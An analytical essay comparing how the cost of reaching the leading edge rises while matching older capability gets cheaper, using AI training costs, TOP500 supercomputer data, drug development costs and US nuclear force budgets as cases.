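# Expensive leading edge, cheap trailing edge: supercomputers, medicines and nuclear weapons as precedents for AI

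## Two costs: reaching the leading edge and matching an old one

In several technologies, the best available performance has become more expensive to reach over time, while any given level of performance has become cheaper to reach again once somebody has reached it. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the current example. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of training the leading models is growing 3.5 times a year. (Training is the long computation that sets a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine how it behaves.) Meanwhile, matching an old model has become far cheaper. OpenAI spent about $43,000 in 2019 to train GPT-2, an early language model. In January 2026 the programmer Andrej Karpathy beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests for about $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026).

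The two facts are consistent because they concern different things. The *leading edge* is the best capability anyone has at a given date, which people in AI usually call the frontier. The *trailing edge* is older capability that is still in use and that many actors can afford. Tracking a cost over time requires holding performance constant at a chosen level, called a *fixed capability*, such as GPT-2's test score or a given calculating speed. The *first-mover cost* is what the first actor spent to reach that level, and the *follower cost* is what a later actor spends to reach it.

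In practice, holding a capability fixed means holding a measurement fixed. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes a model's "performance", a number such as its accuracy on a test, from its "capabilities", the problems it can solve in the world. It is easy to estimate the cost of reaching a given performance but not a given capability, so two models that count as equal on a cost chart may still differ in the problems they can solve.

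The *diffusion lag* is the time between a capability's first appearance at the leading edge and its availability to a stated wider group, so it can differ between groups. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the lag at a year or less for people with a consumer graphics card, based on the best open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) that fit on such a card. The lag would probably be longer for a university that wanted to train an equal model from scratch. Defenders can use the lag to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, when its likely misuses are foreseeable.

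### Why the two costs move apart

The usual explanation began with data rather than money. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker and colleagues (2020) described two effects of AI systems learning to do more with less data. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance requires less data, so more actors can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given amount of data yields better performance.

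Pilz and colleagues carried the idea over to money. An investment of *i* dollars buys some number of computing operations, and the price of hardware determines how many. Those operations then yield a model with performance *p*, and the quality of the algorithms determines how good it is. Written as functions, with *f_h* for hardware and *f_a* for algorithms:

*p = f_a( f_h( i ) )*

Both functions improve with time. The *i* required to reach a given *p* shrinks every year (the access effect), and the *p* achievable with a given *i* rises (the performance effect). A single improvement in chips or algorithms produces both effects.

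Cheaper computing does not itself raise anyone's costs. The leading edge gets more expensive because the actors who hold it increase their spending as well as benefiting from the performance effect. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, while the computation a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023. Cheaper chips therefore account for a factor of roughly 1.5 a year, and developers' budgets must grow by a factor of about 3.4 to make up the rest, close to the 3.5 that Epoch reports. OpenAI has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on computing in 2026, about triple the 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

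A small actor's *absolute capability*, meaning what its tools can do in themselves, therefore grows every year. Its *relative capability*, meaning what those tools can do against the tools of rivals and defenders, need not improve, because the leader benefits from the same advances. Pilz and colleagues get this result from a simplified model in which every actor spends a constant amount, benefits equally from new methods and can use only the AI models it trains. In practice, leaders have raised their spending much faster than anyone else and now publish little about their methods, which widens their advantage. They also sometimes release their models' parameters, and thieves may steal them, which narrows it.

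Followers can also save money, apart from cheaper chips, because somebody else has already found out what works. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, roughly a tenth of it on the final training runs of released models. Much of the rest paid for experiments and unreleased models. A company might avoid a good part of that spending by learning from the leader's publications, from rumours, or just from seeing that something is possible. If so, we would expect followers to spend a larger share of their research computing budgets on final runs. Of the two smaller Chinese companies in the study, MiniMax fits this prediction, at 22.6%, but Z.ai does not clearly fit it, at 12.3%. The evidence is inconclusive, as Denain and Wu say, because it covers only three companies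 and has wide error bars. The saving is plausible, but nobody has a good estimate of its size.

### When an old capability comes within a budget

Suppose that a capability first costs *C0*, and that the cost of matching it then falls by a constant factor *r* each year. After *t* years a follower pays *C0 / r^t*. Set that equal to the follower's budget *B*, solve for *t*, and the result is the time until the capability becomes affordable:

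*time = ln(C0 / B) / ln(r)*

Suppose, for illustration, that a capability costs $100 million when it first appears and a follower has $1 million. The cost has to fall a hundredfold before the follower can afford it. If the cost falls by a factor of 5 each year, the wait is ln(100)/ln(5), or about 2.9 years. At a factor of 2 the wait is about 6.6 years, and at 1.1 it is about 48 years, long enough that price alone keeps the follower out for most purposes.

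If the cost of the leading edge also grows by a factor of 2.5 each year from the same $100 million, it reaches about $1.4 billion after those 2.9 years. The follower can then match the old leading edge for $1 million, while the leader is spending about 1,400 times as much on something better.

Because the formula takes a logarithm, an actor with a tenth of the money ($100,000) waits only about 1.4 years longer if the cost falls fivefold each year. A follower whose budget never grows keeps getting better tools but falls steadily further behind the leader. The capability that the leader reaches one year later starts at $250 million and takes 3.4 years to come down to $1 million, and the next year's takes about 4.

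The formula's weak point is that it treats *r* as constant. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of running AI models through standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell by a factor of 31 per year, while the price for the lowest band fell by a factor of 1.7. A hundredfold fall would take about 1.3 years at the faster rate and about 8.7 years at the slower one. *C0* is also uncertain, because a follower who can skip the leader's failed experiments starts from a lower cost. The formula helps identify which quantities matter, but it predicts dates poorly.

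### A supercomputer, a medicine and a bomb

A supercomputer is a computer that does numerical calculation at or near the highest speed of its day. Scientists use supercomputers for work like forecasting weather and simulating physical systems. The TOP500 list ranks them by their speed on Linpack, a test that involves solving a large system of linear equations, measured in floating-point operations per second (flop/s). Modern supercomputers connect thousands of processors through a fast network, and their builders have often used *commodity parts*, components mass-produced for ordinary buyers. A later builder can match an old speed with newer, cheaper parts, without learning how the original machine worked.

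With medicines, most of the expense is in finding out whether a new drug is safe and works. The company has to show both in clinical studies, which can take years, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) page *Generic Drugs*. A *generic drug* is a copy of an approved medicine, which the regulator licenses on proof that the body absorbs it equivalently. It must have the same active ingredient, strength and dosage form as the original, but its maker does not repeat the animal and human studies, according to the FDA's *Generic Drug Facts*. The generic maker therefore saves the cost of finding out that the drug works, and patents and periods of marketing exclusivity generally determine when it may start selling.

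A fission bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atomic nuclei in a chain reaction. It needs a design and fissile material, in practice highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *About IPFM* calls these materials the key ingredients of nuclear weapons, and Nuclear Monitor (2008), a newsletter, reports the Panel's view that producing them is the most difficult step. Fissile material is a *chokepoint*, an input that is hard to replace, that few can supply and that inspectors can monitor, so whoever controls it controls the capability. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that states could enforce nuclear non-proliferation, at least somewhat, because weapons depend on this physical bottleneck. Toner adds that advances in nuclear technology have not kept shrinking the amount of uranium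 a weapon needs, whereas the computing needed for a given AI task drops quickly. A state can also have the technical means to build a weapon without building one, a condition called *nuclear latency*, so the number of states that could build a bomb can differ from the number that own one.

### Three things that "cheap" can mean

Someone who calls an old capability cheap may mean that it is *cheap to develop again*, so a newcomer can repeat the work and get an equal result for less. Karpathy's $73 model is cheap in this sense. He trained it from scratch, with better chips and methods than OpenAI had in 2019.

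A capability is *cheap to copy* when a newcomer can take the finished thing and skip the work of developing it. An AI model is a file of numbers, so copying one costs almost nothing once its developer has released it or someone has stolen it. Pilz and colleagues point out that such a release is irreversible. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, falls somewhere between copying and developing again, because the developer still has to pay for training but uses some of another developer's work. For example, Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic, which develops Claude, that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation.

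*Cheap to use* means that customers pay little for the output, whoever owns the machinery. AI companies sell access to models on their own computers, so they can charge for use, watch for misuse and cut customers off. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for models with the best combinations of price and score, while the price of running frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Frontier prices rose because newer models are bigger and do more computation per question. Some of the fall in price came from competing sellers accepting lower profit margins, so a falling price of use doesn't prove that anyone could rebuild the model for less.

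| | Cheap to develop again? | Cheap to copy? | Cheap to use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer | Yes, with newer parts | No; every machine needs its own hardware | Often; owners can share or rent out time |
| Medicine | No; the clinical trials would cost a great deal a second time | Yes, when the law allows it | Yes, once several makers compete |
| Fission bomb | Partly; knowledge spreads, but each builder needs fissile material | The design perhaps, the material never | Hardly applies; owners do not sell the use of a bomb |
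| AI model | Yes, for older levels of performance | Yes, after release or theft | Yes, on the developer's terms |

The last cell for the bomb has one partial exception. A state under a "nuclear umbrella" relies on an ally's promise to answer an attack with the ally's own weapons, so it gets some of the benefit of a bomb that the ally controls. An AI customer who pays for each answer is in a loosely similar position.

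The formula for the time until a capability becomes affordable applies to developing the capability again and, with prices in place of costs, to using it, but not to copying it. If the developer of the hypothetical $100 million model published its parameters on launch day, the lag would be zero for anyone with a computer able to run it, whether costs were falling by a factor of 5 a year or not at all. A generic drug may be cheap to make from the start but still have to wait for a patent to expire. The date depends on the developer's decision in the first case and on patent law in the second, so *r* does not affect it.

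## Why the leading edge costs more, and where it does not

Spending at the leading edge can rise for two reasons. Buyers may pay more because they get more, as when a laboratory spends five times as much on a computer that runs a thousand times as fast. When performance grows faster than price in this way, each unit of performance gets cheaper, and so does any older capability that followers want. Buyers may also pay more for the same kind of result, as when a drug company's spending on each approved medicine goes up. A follower who has to repeat that work pays more too.

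### What the fastest computers cost

In 1977 the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), a US weather and climate laboratory, bought a Cray-1A, one of the first commercially successful supercomputers. It cost $8.86 million, including nearly $1 million for disks, and had a peak speed of 160 megaflop/s (million floating-point operations per second), according to NCAR's *CRI Cray-1A S/N 3*. Peak speed is the processors' theoretical maximum, while the Linpack speed that makers of later machines usually quote is measured on a benchmark test.

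Twenty years later Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, received ASCI Red, the first computer to sustain a teraflop/s (a trillion operations per second). Sandia's *DOE ASCI Teraflops Computer Fully Running for First Time* gives a price of $55 million. Route Fifty's *DOE picks Intel to Build teraflops machine* (1995) puts the original agreement at $46 million, so either the price rose before completion or the two figures cover different things.

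Japan's Earth Simulator took first place on the TOP500 list in June 2002, with almost five times the speed of the previous leader. The project cost 60 billion yen, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004*. CBS News' *Supercomputer Shatters Speed Mark* reported an estimate of $350 million to $400 million from an executive of the builder's US subsidiary. The yen figure is higher at the exchange rate of the time, probably because it covers the whole project.

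Roadrunner, which IBM built for the US Los Alamos laboratory, passed a petaflop/s (a thousand trillion operations per second) in 2008. It cost about $120 million for all its phases, according to OSTI's *Roadrunner Supercomputer Breaks the Petaflop Barrier*. Japan launched the K computer project in 2006 with a total budget of about 112 billion yen, or $1.4 billion at the 2011 exchange rate, and the finished machine scored 10.51 petaflop/s, as Fujitsu (2011) announced. For its successor, Fugaku, the chip designer Arm mentions only a "billion-dollar price tag".

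The Department of Energy's *DOE’s NNSA signs $600 million contract to build its first exascale supercomputer* (2019) values the contracts for El Capitan, a supercomputer at the US Lawrence Livermore laboratory, at $600 million. GeekWire quotes a filing in which the builder, Cray, puts its part at about $523 million, including maintenance and other services. El Capitan now runs at 1.809 exaflop/s (an exaflop/s is a million teraflop/s) and ranks second to China's LineShine, which runs at 2.198 exaflop/s, according to IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026).

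| Machine | Price when announced | Price in 2023 dollars | Speed | Cost per teraflop/s in 2023 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1A (1977) | $8.86 million | $45 million | 160 megaflop/s (peak) | $280 billion |
| ASCI Red (1997) | $55 million | $104 million | 1.28 teraflop/s | $82 million |
| Earth Simulator (2002) | $350–400 million | $590–680 million | 35.86 teraflop/s | $17–19 million |
| Roadrunner (2008) | $120 million | $170 million | 1.026 petaflop/s | $166,000 |
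| K computer (2011) | $1.4 billion (whole project) | $1.9 billion | 10.51 petaflop/s | $180,000 |
| Fugaku (2020) | about $1 billion | $1.2 billion | 442 petaflop/s | $2,700 |
| El Capitan (2024; contract 2019) | $600 million | $715 million | 1.809 exaflop/s | $400 |

The 2023 figures multiply each price by the rise in the US consumer price index since its year, a factor of about 5.0 for 1977, 1.9 for 1997, 1.7 for 2002, 1.4 for 2008 and 2011, and 1.2 for 2019 and 2020. The Next Platform's *Driving HPC Performance Up Is Easier Than Keeping The Spending Constant* gives lower figures, also labelled 2023 dollars: $36.8 million for the Cray-1A, $72 million for ASCI Red and $140 million for Roadrunner. Converting Roadrunner's $120 million to $140 million implies that prices rose only 17% in fifteen years, but they rose about 40%. The Next Platform may have carried the figures over from a similar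 table it made in 2015 dollars.

After inflation, El Capitan cost about 16 times as much as the Cray-1A, an average rise of 6% a year, but it is about 11 billion times as fast. The price of a given speed therefore fell by a factor of about 700 million, or an average factor of roughly 1.5 a year. The Next Platform's *Show Me The Money* reported the same pattern on a smaller scale in 2015. Since the Cray-1A, performance had risen more than a billionfold and value for money 225 million-fold.

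### Did the price of the top machine level off?

Most of the rise in the price of the top machine came early. In 2023 dollars, the Earth Simulator cost nearly as much in 2002 as El Capitan did two decades later. Since 2002, the leading machines in the table have cost between $170 million and $1.9 billion, with no steady trend. American machines got more expensive after Roadrunner, but they started from a much lower price than the Japanese ones.

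Exchange rates also distort the comparison. Japan's planned successor to Fugaku, FugakuNEXT, has a development budget of more than 110 billion yen, which Tom's Hardware converts to $740 million. The K computer had almost exactly the same budget in yen, but it looks nearly twice as expensive in dollars because the yen was much stronger in 2011. The most recent American purchase is a $1 billion deal between the Department of Energy and the chip maker AMD for two machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). So a government now pays roughly half a billion to a billion dollars for a flagship computer.

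The price settled there because governments and universities mostly buy the best machine that fits a set budget, as The Next Platform observes, and a supplier that needs more money may lose the sale. IBM agreed to build the Blue Waters machine for the University of Illinois but withdrew because it was going to cost about $1.5 billion. Cray then supplied a different design for $188 million. Suppliers can also absorb part of the cost. Intel delivered the Aurora supercomputer to Argonne National Laboratory years late and took a $300 million write-off on a $500 million deal, so Aurora looks very cheap per teraflop/s partly because Intel's shareholders paid part of the cost. Budgets can also rise a little. The Next Platform reports that the Department of Energy spent about 20% more than it first planned on both El Capitan and Frontier, a machine of the same generation that now runs at 1.353 exaflop/s.

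The price of a machine also depends on how early the buyer wants it. A reader commenting on The Next Platform's article argued that the Earth Simulator, the K computer and Fugaku were expensive because Japan tried to get them several years before the industry would have produced them, and because the Earth Simulator in particular could move data to and from memory much faster than ordinary machines, which hardly improves a Linpack score. An IBM vice president told the Taipei Times (2002) that his company could match the Earth Simulator "in a heartbeat" for far less money, and officials at Livermore claimed better value for ASCI White, their own $110 million machine. Measured by Linpack, however, ASCI White's 7.2 teraflop/s cost about $15 million each, compared with about $10 million each for the Earth Simulator, though ASCI White was also the older machine.

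Although budgets have been steady, the cost of making a leading machine is probably still rising. *Reinventing High Performance Computing* (2022) attributes this to the one-off engineering work that each new generation needs, and to individual transistors no longer getting cheaper. A leading chip factory costs near $10 billion. When transistors got cheaper every year, a fixed budget automatically bought a faster machine. Now the buyer has to pay for cleverer design, which most government agencies cannot afford. The National Academies also pointed to suppliers, who had less reason to design parts for supercomputers because these had become a shrinking share of a computer market that grew fastest at the cheap end.

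AI companies have no such ceiling yet. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.9 a year between 2019 and 2025, and estimates that the hardware for Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $7 billion. The competition for chips affects laboratories too. The Next Platform expects a $200 million budget to buy much less conventional scientific computing in the coming years than it did at the time of El Capitan. It guesses that two planned American machines, Solstice and Discovery, would cost $6 billion and $4 billion to buy outright, although it has also seen a figure of $500 million for Discovery. The Department of Energy's whole Office of Science had $8.24 billion in fiscal 2025, so if the guesses are anywhere near right, the government will be renting part of those machines. The price governments would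 pay levelled off, but the price of the biggest computers has kept rising since private companies began to buy them.

### Eroom's law

Drug development is the clearest case of paying more for the same kind of result. A 2012 paper by Jack Scannell and colleagues, summarised in Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*, found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research and development (R&D) spending had halved roughly every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the name of Moore's law, the steady doubling of the transistors on a chip. Scannell later described the fall as roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, after inflation, which is consistent with halving every nine years. At that rate, spending per approved drug grew by about 8% a year.

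That is not much faster than the 6% for supercomputers, but a buyer of El Capitan got 11 billion times the speed of a Cray-1A, while a company that spent a hundred times as much per drug in 2010 still got one drug. That drug may have been better, but we can't use the law to measure how much better, because a new cancer treatment and a new antibiotic each count as one approval, and medicines have no common benchmark like Linpack.

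Scannell and colleagues proposed four causes. The one most relevant to cheap followers is the "better than the Beatles" problem. A new song would sell badly if every Beatles record were free and nobody ever tired of them. Similarly, a new drug has to compete with every effective drug already on the market, many of them now cheap generics. If they are right, the cheap trailing edge makes the leading edge more expensive, because each successful drug raises the standard the next one must beat. Computers don't have this problem, because an old machine's speed doesn't make a faster one harder to sell.

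Scannell and colleagues also blamed regulators who grow more cautious after each safety scandal and seldom relax. They argued that companies tended to add people and money to projects whether or not this helped. They also thought drug researchers overrated modern laboratory methods, which test huge numbers of molecules against a single biological target but do not reliably pick the ones that work in patients. These causes are hard to separate because they all raised costs over the same decades.

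The evidence on whether the decline has continued since 2010 is mixed. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) found that R&D spending by the same 146 listed companies stayed about flat after inflation from 2014 to 2019. With flat spending, Eroom's law predicts about a third fewer approvals after five years. FDA approvals vary from year to year, but they did not fall by nearly that much. However, *R&D Costs of New Medicines* (Simoens and Huys, 2021), a review of published estimates, concluded that the cost per medicine had increased over time. Six years is also a short period for judging a trend measured over sixty. The old rate of decline has probably not continued, but this evidence does not show that drugs have started to get cheaper to develop.

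### What one new drug costs

Estimates of the cost of a drug start with out-of-pocket spending, the money that goes into laboratory work and clinical trials on a drug that wins approval. The next step adds the failures, since a company has to pay for several candidates to get one success. The last adds the cost of capital, meaning the return that investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. For a single stage of development,

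*cost per approved drug = (c / p) × (1 + k)^t*

where *c* is the stage's cost for one candidate, *p* is the chance that a candidate entering that stage eventually wins approval, *k* is the annual cost of capital and *t* is the number of years between the spending and the approval. The total is the sum over all the stages.

Suppose that a stage costs $50 million per candidate, one candidate in five succeeds, and approval comes eight years later. Each success then costs an average of $250 million, including the failures. Over eight years, a cost of capital of 8.1%, the rate Mulcahy and colleagues used, raises that to about $466 million. A rate of 11% raises it to about $576 million. Critics of the industry sometimes object to counting this increase because no one is billed for it, but an investor who ignored it would earn less than by buying shares in something else.

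Failures and the cost of capital make up most of the estimated cost of a new drug. In *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024) put the mean cost at $172.7 million in direct spending, $515.8 million with failures included, and $879.3 million with the cost of capital as well. The $515.8 million figure is the right one to compare with supercomputer prices, which are also cash figures that exclude the cost of capital.

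Published estimates of the cost of developing a drug still differ a lot. The best known is DiMasi and colleagues' 2016 figure of $2.56 billion, which *Rethinking pharmaceutical development* repeats. Wouters and colleagues found a median near $1 billion in 2020. The most recent estimate, by Mulcahy and colleagues, has a median of $708 million and a mean of $1.31 billion.

| Estimate, with failures and cost of capital | Where the cost data came from | Cost per new drug |
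|---|---|---|
| DiMasi and colleagues (2016) | Confidential figures from companies, for drugs they invented themselves | Mean $2.56 billion |
| Wouters and colleagues (2020) | Public accounts, mostly of smaller firms | Median near $1 billion |
| Sertkaya and colleagues | Public and proprietary data | Mean $879 million |
| Mulcahy and colleagues | Public accounts of 268 firms, matched to their clinical trials | Median $708 million, mean $1.31 billion |

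Part of the gap is the difference between a mean and a median. Most drugs cost moderate sums and a few cost enormous ones, which raises the mean. Mulcahy and colleagues studied 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019. Leaving out two of them, a cancer drug that its maker tested against many diseases at once and an osteoporosis drug with unusually large trials, cut the mean from $1.31 billion to $950 million and the median by less than a tenth. They prefer the median for policy debates because it describes a typical drug. That is reasonable for estimating what one company should expect to spend. For Eroom's law, the mean is the right figure because the law divides all of the industry's spending by all of its approvals.

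The source of the data matters at least as much. Outsiders cannot check the confidential figures that companies gave DiMasi and colleagues. Wouters and colleagues used public accounts, but large firms seldom publish spending for individual drugs, so their sample over-represented smaller companies. Mulcahy and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating how much an additional patient-month (one patient in a trial for one month) adds to a company's total R&D bill, about $6,500 on their main measure, and multiplying that by the patient-months in each drug's trials. This includes overheads and early research that other studies omit or guess at. But it spreads a company's costs evenly across patient-months, so it underestimates the cost of a drug with small trials but very expensive laboratory work.

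Increasing the cost of capital from 6% to 11% raised the mean from $1.18 billion to $1.51 billion, so the choice of interest rate explains only part of the gap with DiMasi's figure. A deliberately generous estimate, which included trials still running at approval and charged each drug the full cost of trials it shared, gave $1.72 billion. Most of the remaining gap must come from which drugs and companies were sampled and what the companies reported. Costs varied as widely between drugs as between studies, with the middle half of the 38 drugs ranging from $247 million to $1.42 billion.

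### The cost of keeping an arsenal

After 1945 the leading edge in nuclear weapons moved from the fission bomb to thermonuclear weapons, which also release energy by fusing light atomic nuclei and can be far more powerful. It also came to include the missiles, submarines and aircraft that carry the weapons, and the radars, satellites and communications that warn of an attack and pass on orders. Very few states can afford all of this, and the United States has the most detailed public accounts of the cost.

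The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares cost estimates for the US Congress, projects in *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) that current plans for US nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over that period, or about $95 billion a year. Only part of that buys anything new. CBO assigns $357 billion to operating and sustaining the forces, $309 billion to modernising delivery systems and the weapons they carry, $79 billion to modernising command, communications and early warning, and $72 billion to the laboratories and factories. The remaining $129 billion is an allowance for costs running over budget. That may be too little, since Landay reported for Reuters that the total leaves out an 81% cost overrun on Sentinel, a new land-based missile.

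CBO's ten-year estimates of the cost of U.S. nuclear forces have risen quickly. CBO's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2019 to 2028* gives $494 billion, which is $94 billion more than its 2017 estimate. The Arms Control Association's *Projected Cost of U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Rises* reports an estimate of $634 billion for 2021 to 2030, and the estimate for 2023 to 2032 was $756 billion. The latest estimate is about 2.4 times the one from 2017. Some of the increase is due to inflation. Some also comes from the change in the years covered, because each new estimate drops two early years and adds two later ones, when more of the replacement programmes are in full production.

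Rising spending on nuclear weapons does not show that the weapons are improving in proportion, or even much. CBO's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2023 to 2032* notes that for several decades the United States fielded no new nuclear weapons or delivery systems and extended the life of the old ones instead. Much of today's spending replaces equipment that has reached the end of that extended life. The new submarines and missiles will presumably be harder to find or stop than the old ones, but no single measure, like flop/s for supercomputers, captures the improvement. It is therefore unclear whether the cost of a unit of nuclear capability has risen or fallen, but staying at the leading edge costs the United States about $95 billion a year, whether or not that edge advances.

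### Which cases fit

Supercomputers fit the pattern most closely. The top machine became more expensive while matching an older machine's speed became far cheaper, and the same advances in chips caused much of both changes. But governments stopped raising their budgets much beyond a billion dollars, so spending on the leading edge need not grow forever.

Drugs fit this pattern only in part. Reaching the leading edge did get much more expensive, at least until about 2010, but this was because each result cost more to get. Eroom's law does not make an old drug cheaper to develop again. Old drugs get cheap because drug law lets generic makers rely on the original trials. If regulators withdrew that permission, a follower's cost would jump back towards the first mover's.

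Nuclear weapons fit the pattern least well. The United States spends a large and growing amount on them, but this is a running cost, and much of it goes to maintaining and replacing what the country already has. A state that wanted only a simple fission bomb would pay none of the $946 billion, so we can learn very little from that figure about the cost of following.

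## How long the trailing edge lags: the TOP500 list

To measure how long other people wait to match the fastest computer, we need dated speeds for the leading machine and for ordinary ones, rather than prices. Supercomputing has an unusually good record of both. The TOP500 list, published every June and November since June 1993, ranks the 500 fastest computers known to its editors.

Hans Meuer and Erich Strohmaier of the University of Mannheim started the list because supercomputers improved too quickly for any fixed definition to last. TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993* explains that they instead defined a supercomputer as a machine fast enough to make the list, so the threshold would rise as computers improved. They chose 500 because their market surveys had found more than 500 but fewer than 1,000 large vector computers (machines that apply one operation to a whole row of numbers) around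 the world.

The TOP500 ranked machines by Linpack because it was the only test with results for nearly all of them. Linpack measures how fast a machine solves a system of linear equations in double precision (64 bits per number), and the owner chooses the number of equations. The first leader, a CM-5 at Los Alamos, solved 52,224 equations at 59.7 gigaflop/s (billion operations per second), less than half its peak speed of 131 gigaflop/s, according to TOP500's *CM-5/1024*. El Capitan has a higher peak than LineShine, at 2,821 petaflop/s against 2,736, but ranks below it because it reaches a smaller share of its peak on Linpack (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2026).

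### The lag

The lag for a given speed is the time between the first list on which No. 1 reached it and the first list on which No. 500 did. This is the diffusion lag, with the 500th-fastest listed machine representing the wider group. Since the lists come out every six months, each lag could be wrong by about half a year.

| Speed | First reached by No. 1 | First reached by No. 500 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
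| 59.7 gigaflop/s | CM-5, June 1993 | June 2001 | 8 years |
| 1 teraflop/s | ASCI Red, June 1997 | June 2005 | 8 years |
| 1 petaflop/s | Roadrunner, June 2008 | June 2019 | 11 years |
| 2.57 petaflop/s | Tianhe-1A, November 2010 | November 2025 | 15 years |

The entry level, the speed of the No. 500 machine, rose from 850 gigaflop/s in November 2004 to 1.166 teraflop/s in June 2005, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2005). It reached 1.021 petaflop/s in June 2019, on the first list made up entirely of petaflop machines (TOP500, 2019). The last row uses the November 2025 entry level of 2.57 petaflop/s, from *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026). The Chinese machine Tianhe-1A had led the list at that speed fifteen years earlier.

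The slowest machine on the November 2026 list ran at 2.857 petaflop/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). That speed would have led the list of November 2010. The Tokyo Institute of Technology's Tsubame 2.0, which ranked fourth in November 2010 at 1.19 petaflop/s according to ServerWatch's *Top500 Supercomputing List Reveals Computing Trends*, would be too slow for the November 2026 list. The slowest machine of November 2026 is also faster than all 500 machines of June 2005 combined, which totalled 1.69 petaflop/s.

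### The ratio

The ratio is the speed of No. 1 divided by the speed of No. 500 on the same list. The figure for 1993 uses an entry level of 422 megaflop/s, from a chart of the list's first 25 years in Strohmaier's *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List* (2018).

| List | No. 1 | No. 500 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 59.7 gigaflop/s | 0.422 gigaflop/s | 141 |
| June 2005 | 136.8 teraflop/s | 1.166 teraflop/s | 117 |
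| June 2015 | 33.86 petaflop/s | 0.164 petaflop/s | 206 |
| June 2019 | 148.8 petaflop/s | 1.021 petaflop/s | 146 |
| November 2020 | 442 petaflop/s | 1.32 petaflop/s | 335 |
| November 2026 | 2,198 petaflop/s | 2.857 petaflop/s | 770 |

The ratio of No. 1's speed to No. 500's was almost the same in 2019 as in 1993, because both had become about 2.4 to 2.5 million times faster. It rose and fell in between, since a new record machine raises the ratio until the rest of the list catches up. Since 2019 the ratio has grown, because No. 1 has become about 15 times faster and No. 500 only 2.8 times faster.

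The lag had already grown from 8 years to 11 by 2019, while the ratio was still about what it had been in 1993. To see how that can happen, let *R* be the ratio when a speed first tops the list, and let *g* be the factor by which the speed of No. 500 grows each year afterwards. Then

*lag = ln(R) / ln(g)*

This is the formula for when a capability becomes affordable, with speeds in place of costs. With a speed ratio of 141 and growth by a factor of 1.9 a year, roughly the rate of the 1990s, the lag is 7.7 years, close to the 8 years that No. 500 took to match the CM-5. If growth slows, the lag gets longer even when the ratio stays the same.

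LineShine entered the list in June 2026 at 826 times the speed of No. 500. If the speed of No. 500 grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, it would match LineShine in about 10 years. At a factor of 1.55, it would take about 15 years. Since June 2019 the entry level has grown by a factor of only about 1.15 a year, and at that rate it would take 48 years. That is a poor forecast, because it assumes that an unusually slow period will last half a century, but it shows how sensitive the lag is to the rate of growth at the bottom of the list.

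### Why the lag grew

The first slowdown came in 2008. The speed of the No. 500 machine grew by 90% a year from 1994 to 2008 and by 55% a year after that, according to eWeek's *Supercomputing Trends*, which covers the lists up to late 2015. The Next Platform (2019) reported that Strohmaier blamed the end of Dennard scaling, the tendency of smaller transistors to use proportionally less power. Until it broke down in the mid-2000s, engineers could pack more transistors onto a chip and run them faster without making the chip hotter. After that, a buyer who wanted a much faster machine needed more chips, more electricity or a different kind of processor.

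Chips probably don't explain all of the slowdown. The speed of No. 500 began growing more slowly during the recession that started in 2008, but the combined speed of all 500 machines kept growing at its old pace until June 2013. If chips had been the only cause, we would expect both to have slowed at about the same time. Tight budgets may have hit the bottom of the list first, although growth there stayed slow long after the recession ended. In its own analysis, TOP500 also suspected that Moore's law was slowing, but found no definitive cause.

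Strohmaier found that the slowdown since 2013 also coincided with owners keeping their machines about twice as long. Longer use makes the entry level rise more slowly, because it rises only when new machines push old ones off the bottom. In June 2005, 201 machines from the list published six months earlier had become too slow to stay on, according to TOP500 (2005). In June 2019 the slowest machine on the new list had ranked 406th on the previous one, so at least 94 had dropped off. In November 2026 only 27 new machines joined, the fewest since the project began.

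The editors attribute the 2026 figure largely to the AI boom. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) says that memory and other components are hard to get because the largest cloud companies dominate the market, and quotes the editors' view that growth has shifted towards "AI factories", very large clusters of AI chips. The rest of the November list is consistent with a shortage of new machines. The top ten did not change, and the fastest newcomer, South Korea's Hanggang, came in 12th at 342.6 petaflop/s. The combined speed of all 500 rose by 4.4% in six months, while the entry level rose by 7.3%.

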